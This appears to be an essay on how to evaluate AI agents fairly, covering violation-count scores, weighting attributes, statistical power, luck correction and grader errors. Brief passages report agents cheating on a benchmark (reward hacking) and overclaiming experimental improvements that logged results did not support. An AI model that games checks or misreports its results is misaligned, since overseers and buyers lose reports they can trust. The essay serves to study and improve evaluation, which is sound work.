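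Shi and colleagues score reward hacking by counting violations. An agent with *k* violations scores 1/(1 + *k*), so hundreds of harmless actions in a long run don't dilute a violation. The first violation lowers the score by 0.50, the second by 0.17 and the third by 0.08, so an agent that has already broken a rule loses less by breaking another. The measure flagged 10 of the 11 runs that a benchmark's auditors had found cheating. It also flagged 13 others, though it covers some violations that the auditors didn't rule on, such as picking the best result from several identical runs.

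None of these ratios measures whether a conclusion was right, so an agent gets credit for judging an experiment's result even if its judgment is wrong. Shi and colleagues compared agents' claims with logged results on two benchmarks. Of the experiments that agents called improvements, only 16% on one benchmark and 29% on the other had beaten the run's previous best. An evaluator should check correctness separately wherever the outcomes are known.

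### What happens to attributes that nobody rewards?

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, examine workers who divide their effort between several tasks. If an employer can measure only some of the tasks and rewards those more strongly, workers give up more pay when they spend time on the others. Paying teachers for test results, for example, may lead them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. When workers would do some of the unmeasured work willingly, a fixed wage can produce better results than a bonus. Employers can also put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs.

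An AI agent with a limited number of tool calls faces a similar choice. Suppose it divides ten calls between testing a software change, which improves correctness, and collecting evidence for its report. Its score on each attribute is proportional to the square root of the number of calls it uses for that attribute. With equal weights, the best split is five calls each. If correctness has three times the weight of evidence, the best split is nine calls for correctness and one for evidence, which raises the correctness score by 34% and lowers the evidence score by 55%. If evidence has no weight, it gets no calls.

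Here the agent works as hard as its budget allows, but on the wrong things, whereas the effort problem in the previous section was getting an agent to work at all.

The training experiment in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, described in the first section, fits the argument, because the model neglected relevance until the reward covered it. But this is just one experiment, and adding relevance to the reward lowered precision only slightly, so the model may not have faced a limit that forced a trade-off between relevance and precision.

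Holmström and Milgrom's case for fixed wages applies less directly to AI models, because a model has no wage and training can weaken a useful habit that the reward doesn't cover. A developer can use a weaker reward or train for less time, which should preserve more of the original behavior. Separating the jobs is easier, since one agent can make the decision and another can check its evidence.

The combination rule also affects what a model learns. In the training method that Terven and colleagues used, each response's learning signal is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If all eight responses to a hard question are wrong, a weighted sum of correctness and evidence gives a positive signal to the ones with the best evidence, so the model may learn to present wrong answers more convincingly. Multiplying the two scores removes that signal because every wrong answer gets zero,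 but the model also learns nothing from that question, including how to gather evidence.

Summing the scores can also give an attribute more or less influence than its weight suggests. If all eight responses are right, correctness adds the same amount to each total, so only the evidence scores affect what the model learns. Developers who train on several attributes should therefore track each one on a separate set of cases rather than only the total.

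### One total or a profile of scores?

An agent's total score can improve while the agent gets worse for a particular buyer. Peng and colleagues added an instruction that stopping was acceptable when an earlier check had failed. The table shows how three of the models responded.

| | Overall score | Right when it should stop or change course | Right when it should continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.662 → 0.717 | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
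| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.557 → 0.654 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.592 → 0.575 | 23% → 23% | 79% → 77% |

With the instruction, GPT-6 Astra's overall score rose, but it also made more wrong decisions. Its errors fell by about 29 on the 52 decisions where it should have stopped or changed course, and rose by about 37 on the 248 where it should have continued. The instruction would therefore help a buyer only if wrongly continuing did at least 1.3 times as much harm as wrongly stopping or changing course. Claude Fable 5.1 improved on one kind of decision without getting worse on the other, so almost any buyer would prefer it with the instruction.

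A profile of separate scores lets each buyer make these comparisons, and it can narrow the choice without any weights. DuMateBench reports the average time per task and the quality of the work. For 14 of its 20 combinations of agent and model, another combination was both faster and better. A buyer who cares only about time and the final score can ignore those 14. To choose among the other six, the buyer must decide how much a higher score matters compared with a faster result. The best of the six scored 0.855 and took about 17 minutes per task, while the fastest scored 0.783 and took under five.

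If a profile includes enough attributes, most developers can find one on which their agent comes first, and advertise that. A profile without margins of error also doesn't show that some scores are much less reliable than others. When the same language model scored the same research log twice, Shi and colleagues' revision scores differed by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.25 between different agent models. For experiment scores, the difference was 0.05 between repeat scorings and 0.23 between agent models.

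A developer who must pick one version of an agent, or train on one reward, still needs a total or some other fixed rule for combining the scores. As with the penalty for a wrong decision, the people who bear the consequences should choose the rule in advance, and the evaluator should publish the separate scores alongside the result. The evaluator can also recalculate the ranking under other reasonable weights, as Peng and colleagues did. If two agents swap ranks, as Claude Code and OpenCode do, the evaluator should report the weight at which they swap instead of declaring a winner.

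## How can good judgment be told from good luck?

Two agents can also swap ranks because one was lucky. Chance partly determines outcomes, such as whether a careless approval causes an incident. An agent may also decide differently when run twice on the same case, and the grader, whether a person or a language model, sometimes marks a right decision wrong or a wrong one right.

Scoring more cases averages out chance and variation between runs, but not a grading error that consistently favors the same agent. Running the agent repeatedly on the same cases helps only if its decisions vary. Suppose agent A has a 95% chance of being right each time it runs on a routine change and a 65% chance on a hard one. Its average score has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point with one run on each of 1,000 changes, and about 0.6 with five runs on each. If A makes the same decision about a given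 change every time, the standard error stays at 1.0 however many runs are added.

### Judging decisions by their results

People let luck influence how they judge a decision even when they know the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described decisions to students, including the probabilities the decision-maker faced, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking. In one case, a doctor decides to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The man recovers in some versions of the story and dies in others.

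The table gives average ratings from four of the five experiments. The scale ran from −3 to 3 in the first and from −30 to 30 in the others.

| Experiment | Participants | Decision | Rating after a good result | Rating after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Heart operation | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 41 | Heart operation | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 40 | Taking an 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
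| 4 | 29 | Heart operation | 18.6 | 15.6 |

Most participants who gave an opinion thought that results shouldn't count. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight people whether results should count, and the seven who said no still gave higher ratings after good results. In the fourth, they counted only ratings from people who considered the result irrelevant, and found the same bias. It also affected these participants' predictions of how competent the doctor would be in future.

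In the fifth experiment, 111 students said whether they would let a classmate choose decks of cards for both of them. A red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. When the classmate started with the unknown deck, switched to the half-red one and won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and one became less willing. When the classmate made the same switch but lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing classmate had made the better decision, because drawing a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch, while drawing a red one is a reason to stay.

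These were small groups of students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people recruited online and found the effect its title describes.

Baron and Hershey point out that a result is legitimate evidence about a decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose half of an agent's approvals are careful and lead to an incident 2% of the time, while the other half are careless and lead to an incident 10% of the time. An incident raises the probability that the approval was careless from 50% to 83%, and the absence of one lowers it only to 48%. But if the agent's log already shows whether it made the right checks, the incident gives no further evidence of whether the approval was careless. An evaluator with a full log can therefore ask graders to rate the decision before they learn the result.

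### How many cases does a comparison need?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges researchers to apply standard statistics to tests of language models, including comparisons between two models. These statistics show that small differences take a lot of cases to detect. Suppose one agent is right on 89% of cases in the long run, another is right on 87%, and each decides *n* independent cases. The gap between their scores has a standard error of

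√((0.89 × 0.11 + 0.87 × 0.13) / *n*) = √(0.211 / *n*).

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap. If that gap is two points, the interval just excludes zero with about 2,000 cases per agent. But when the true gap is two points, chance will make the observed gap smaller about half the time, and a test of this size will miss the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gap must be 2.8 standard errors, which requires about 4,100 cases per agent. A one-point gap would require about 16,000.

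Giving both agents the same cases reduces these numbers, because agents tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared successive versions of coding agents and found a typical correlation of 0.615 between two versions' results on the same tasks. At that correlation, the better agent in this example would be right and the other wrong on 5.1% of cases, and the reverse would happen on 3.1%. The remaining 92% don't show which agent is better. Adding easy cases that both agents get right therefore lengthens a test without making it much more informative.

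Related cases have the opposite effect. If cases come in groups of *m*, such as changes to the same project, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9. (When both agents decide the same cases, *r* is the correlation between the differences in their results.)

| Cases | Number for the interval just to exclude zero | Number for an 80% chance of detection |
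|---|---|---|
| Different cases for each agent | 2,000 | 4,100 |
| Different cases, in related groups of ten | 3,800 | 7,900 |
| Same cases for both agents | 780 | 1,600 |
| Same cases, in related groups of ten | 1,500 | 3,000 |

Repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated. Li analyzed two customer-service agents that had each attempted 155 tasks four times. If an agent's attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.5, its 620 attempts would provide only about as much information as 250 independent ones. Li therefore treated each task's attempts as a group when calculating uncertainty.

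Agents that decided the same cases can differ clearly even when their separate margins of error overlap. In an early ForecastBench ranking by Karger and colleagues, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 (95% interval 0.076 to 0.116), and the public's median forecast scored 0.121 (0.101 to 0.141). These intervals overlap, but in a comparison on the same questions, the probability of so large a gap was less than 0.1% if the two were equally good.

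### Score the decision instead of the result

If a strong enough reference exists, an evaluator can compare each decision with what the reference would have done and ignore the result. Regan and Haworth do this for chess players in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*. They use chess programs, ideally far stronger than any human, to rate the quality of the moves, and they test their formulas on games by players of known strength. A game has only one result but often dozens of moves, so this method gets much more information from each game.

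The reference can be wrong, though. ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* shows ten program versions' evaluations of one position from a 1914 game, which range from −0.35 to +0.20 and so differ on which side is ahead. Scoring players against such a reference favors those who make the same mistakes it does.

The same bias can be large with AI agents. Suppose an evaluator scores yes-or-no decisions by whether they agree with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. An agent that was right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes were independent of the reviewer's, would score 86%, while an agent that copied the reviewer would score 100%.

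Scoring decisions also doesn't remove the advantage of facing easy ones. A chess player who steers toward simple positions will find good moves more often, so a plain average of move quality would still reward the player for choosing simple positions.

### Subtract the effect of chance

In poker, luck can hide a large difference in skill even over tens of thousands of hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than nine big blinds (standard compulsory bets) per 100 hands. Professionals consider that margin huge, but it was only borderline statistically significant.

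Their method, AIVAT, estimates how much each chance event helped a player and subtracts that amount from the result. It uses a *value function*, which estimates how much the player can expect to win from a given position. The correction for an event is

average estimated value over everything that could have happened − estimated value after what did happen.

Suppose the next card is equally likely to be good, neutral or bad for the player, with estimated values of +6, 0 and −6 chips, which average 0. If the good card comes, AIVAT subtracts 6 chips from the player's result, and if the bad one comes, it adds 6.

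The corrected results are right on average even if the value function is inaccurate. If it wrongly gave +9, 0 and −3, the average would be 2 and the corrections would be −7, +2 and +5, which still average zero. A poor value function only removes less of the luck. AIVAT also corrects for a player's own random choices, if the evaluator knows how likely the player was to make each one. It also averages over the hidden cards that the player could have held.

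In a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the results by 68%, from about 26 chips to 8. The number of hands required falls with the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many would give the same precision. The benefit depends on the value function. In a much smaller version of poker, when the function matched the way both players played, knowing one player's strategy was enough to reduce the standard deviation by 99.8%. When one player called or raised at random, the reduction was between 48% and 75%.

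The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that the evaluator chose the value function before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) broke this assumption by adjusting the value function to suit the data from 10,000 hands of an experiment with the poker program Pluribus. Under one version, every player appeared to win about two big blinds per hand, roughly 20 times what poker players call an immense win rate. Using other versions, they could show with overwhelming statistical significance that any given player had won, or that the same player had lost.

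Kim and Sandholm also give more weight to hands whose estimated values are less uncertain. This reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43%, but it can introduce bias. A similar weighting for AI agents might give the most weight to predictable cases, which would favor the agents that handle those cases best.

Evaluators can remove luck this way when they know the probabilities of the chance events, as in a simulated office where a program decides which server fails, but in real work they rarely do. The correction also doesn't adjust for the choice of opponents or cases. A poker player who plays only beginners will still have good results after it, and so will an agent that takes only easy cases.

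### Score against a probability

A forecast can be good even if the unlikely outcome happens. Suppose many events each have a true probability of 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 40%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22, a difference of 0.01. On a single event, chance moves the difference between their scores by about 0.09, so an evaluator would need about 660 independent events for an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference.

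If the evaluator knew the true probability, it could tell the two forecasts apart immediately, because their squared distances from that probability would be 0 and 0.01. In a simulation, the evaluator can estimate the probability by restarting the simulation 100 times from the moment of the forecast and counting how often the event happens. The estimate would typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points, but the evaluator would need only about seven events, instead of 660, to tell the forecasts apart.

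Random error in the estimate adds the same expected amount to both forecasters' scores, so it doesn't favor either, but systematic error does. If the simulation makes the event happen 40% of the time instead of 30%, the forecaster who says 40% looks perfect and the better forecaster, who says 30%, is penalized 0.01. An agent scored this way does best by predicting the estimate rather than stating the probability it believes. The same is true when the estimate is a market price, which may be the best estimate available outside a simulation.

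### What should happen to small records?

When an evaluator tests many agents, the best score is usually due partly to luck. If 20 agents are each right 85% of the time in the long run, and each decides 200 different cases, the highest score will be about 90% on average.

*Shrinkage* corrects for this by moving each agent's score toward the average, and moves small records furthest. One simple version adds *k* imaginary cases on which the agent does exactly as well as the average agent:

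adjusted score = (right decisions + *k* × average score) / (cases + *k*).

The right *k* is smaller when agents' true accuracies vary more. If those accuracies average 85% with a standard deviation of four percentage points, *k* should be about 80.

| Agent's record | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 19 right of 20 | 95% | 87.0% |
| 1,820 right of 2,000 | 91% | 90.8% |
| 15 right of 20 | 75% | 83.0% |
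| 1,500 right of 2,000 | 75% | 75.4% |

The agent with 20 cases falls behind the one with 2,000, which is sensible because 19 right answers out of 20 could easily be luck. Shrinkage helps buyers make fewer mistakes on average when they choose among many agents, but it harms an excellent newcomer because its adjusted score takes time to catch up. If the newcomer keeps getting 95% right, its adjusted score will be only about 92% after 200 cases.

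It also helps weak agents with short records. An agent that is right 75% of the time gets 83.0% if it decides 20 cases and 75.4% if it decides 2,000, so its developer has an incentive to keep the record short. The evaluator can remove it by requiring every agent to decide the same number of cases. New York's report cards were stricter and left out surgeons with too few operations.

Evaluators who shrink an agent's score toward an average must take that average from similar cases. If most agents do routine work, shrinking a hard-case specialist's raw score toward the average for all agents gives the specialist undeserved credit. Subtracting too much for difficulty takes away credit it deserves. Evaluators should therefore adjust for difficulty before shrinking.

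### When the grader is wrong

Even experts don't always agree on whether an agent succeeded. Li reports that two experts gave the same verdict on 89.3% of 84 runs by web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser. The uncertainty range is wide, roughly 81% to 94%, but the rate of disagreement is much larger than many of the differences evaluators hope to detect.

If a grader makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates for two agents, the measured gap between them shrinks, but the same agent still scores higher. If the grader misjudges 5% of right decisions and 5% of wrong ones, a two-point gap shrinks to 1.8 points, and the number of cases needed per agent in the earlier example rises from 4,100 to about 6,400.

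Li found that automated graders' error rates also depend on the agent. Three language models judged changes by 35 coding agents on 250 software tasks, and Li compared their verdicts with test results. One of the graders, GPT-6 Sol, accepted as few as 2% of one agent's failed changes and as many as 69% of another's. On the same tasks, the graders accepted failed changes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half. A strong agent's failed work may look more convincing.

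The tests are sometimes wrong too. Another language model, which was given the maintainers' own solution, reviewed a sample of changes that had failed the tests but that most of the graders had accepted. It disputed the test result for 23% of them. These disputes weren't concentrated among the stronger agents' changes, so errors in the tests probably don't explain the pattern.

These errors can make an upgrade look better than it is. In 8 of 60 comparisons between two versions of an agent, the grader's verdicts showed a statistically clear improvement but the tests did not.

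Measuring the grader's errors on the old version and correcting the new version's score for them can make matters worse. Suppose two versions are each right half the time. The grader accepts 85% of right decisions from both, but 60% of the old version's wrong decisions and 65% of the new version's. The new version then appears 2.5 points better. Correcting its score with the old version's error rates gives

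(0.75 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.60,

so it now appears ten points better. In Li's comparisons of coding agents, this kind of correction raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Sometimes the grader and the reference measure different things. In a retail customer service test, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the benchmark's own reward but 17.8 points above it on GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. The written policy prohibited agents from using a tool and answering the customer in the same turn, and Claude broke this rule in every conversation. The benchmark's reward didn't account for the rule, but nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited it. A buyer who cares about the rule might prefer GPT-6 Sol's ranking.

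In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) had a grader, Astra, judge saved runs by two web agents on 300 tasks, and changed only the question they asked it. The agents were based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. When they asked Astra whether each task had probably succeeded, the Claude agent led by 8.33 points. When they asked whether the record supported success, its lead fell to 1.33 points. The next table shows the results when Astra could also leave a run unresolved.

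| Astra's verdict | Claude's runs | Qwen's runs |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows success | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| The record shows failure | 62.5% | 74.3% |
| The record doesn't settle it | 23.2% | 12.7% |

Claude had fewer clear failures but more runs whose records didn't show whether it had succeeded. Counting those runs as failures removes most of its lead. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance whether an agent must only succeed or also leave evidence that it did, and report unresolved cases separately.

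Making two models' scores more accurate can make the gap between them less accurate. In one setting tested by Wang and colleagues, the grader scored Qwen 6.50 points too low and Claude 5.83 points too low, so the gap was off by only 0.67. After a correction, Qwen's score was 1.52 points too low and Claude's was 5.37 points too high. Both scores were closer to the truth, but the gap was off by 6.89 points.

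Wang and colleagues instead estimate the gap directly. People label both agents' runs on a random sample of 50 tasks, and the grader's verdicts on all the tasks then correct for an unrepresentative sample:

estimated gap = labeled gap + *b* × (grader's gap on all tasks − grader's gap on the sample).

The number *b* reflects how well the grader's verdicts track the labels within the sample. If the labels show an 8-point gap, the grader shows 12 points on the sample and 7 on all tasks, and *b* is 0.5, the estimate is 8 + 0.5 × (7 − 12) = 5.5 points. This method had smaller errors than using the 50 labeled pairs alone. On the coding tasks, Li found that a similar method helped only a little, narrowing the margin of error by about 5% with 80 labeled tasks. The estimate still depends mostly on the human labels or another trustworthy reference.

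### Do grading errors favor easy cases?

The effect depends on which mistakes the grader makes and in which cases. The table shows how five invented graders score agent A, which decides on all 1,000 software changes, and agent B, which decides on only the 800 routine ones.

| Grader's errors | A's score | B's score | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 93.0% | 4.0 points |
| Rejects 13% of right decisions and accepts 66% of wrong ones | 84.7% | 85.5% | 0.8 |
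| Accepts 25% of wrong routine decisions and 12% of wrong hard ones | 90.8% | 94.8% | 3.9 |
| Accepts 30% of wrong routine decisions and 70% of wrong hard ones | 95.1% | 95.1% | 0.0 |
| Rejects 2% of right routine decisions and 20% of right hard ones, and accepts 10% of wrong ones | 86.0% | 91.8% | 5.9 |

Only the last grader increases B's advantage, because it often fails to recognize good work on hard changes. A grader that accepts wrong decisions mostly helps A, which makes more of them. Even a grader that is twice as lenient on routine changes barely alters the gap.

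Evidence conflicts on how graders' leniency varies with task difficulty. For web agents, Li found that graders accepted 12.4% of failed runs on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. On coding tasks, by contrast, the acceptance rate for failed changes was 38 to 48 percentage points higher on tasks that no other agent had solved than on tasks that all the others had solved.

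*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 language models as graders of agents that operate computers. The graders accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. On 284 runs that were especially hard to judge, even the best grader was right less than 70% of the time, and the average was 52%. This leniency would tend to narrow B's lead if hard work is also hard to grade, which isn't always the case.

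A strict grader is more likely to favor B. It counts a success only when the record supports it, so an agent loses credit for correct work it can't document, and long or complicated tasks may leave more gaps in the record. To find out which agent the grader's errors favor, an evaluator can have people check random samples of accepted and rejected decisions, separately for each agent and for routine and hard cases.
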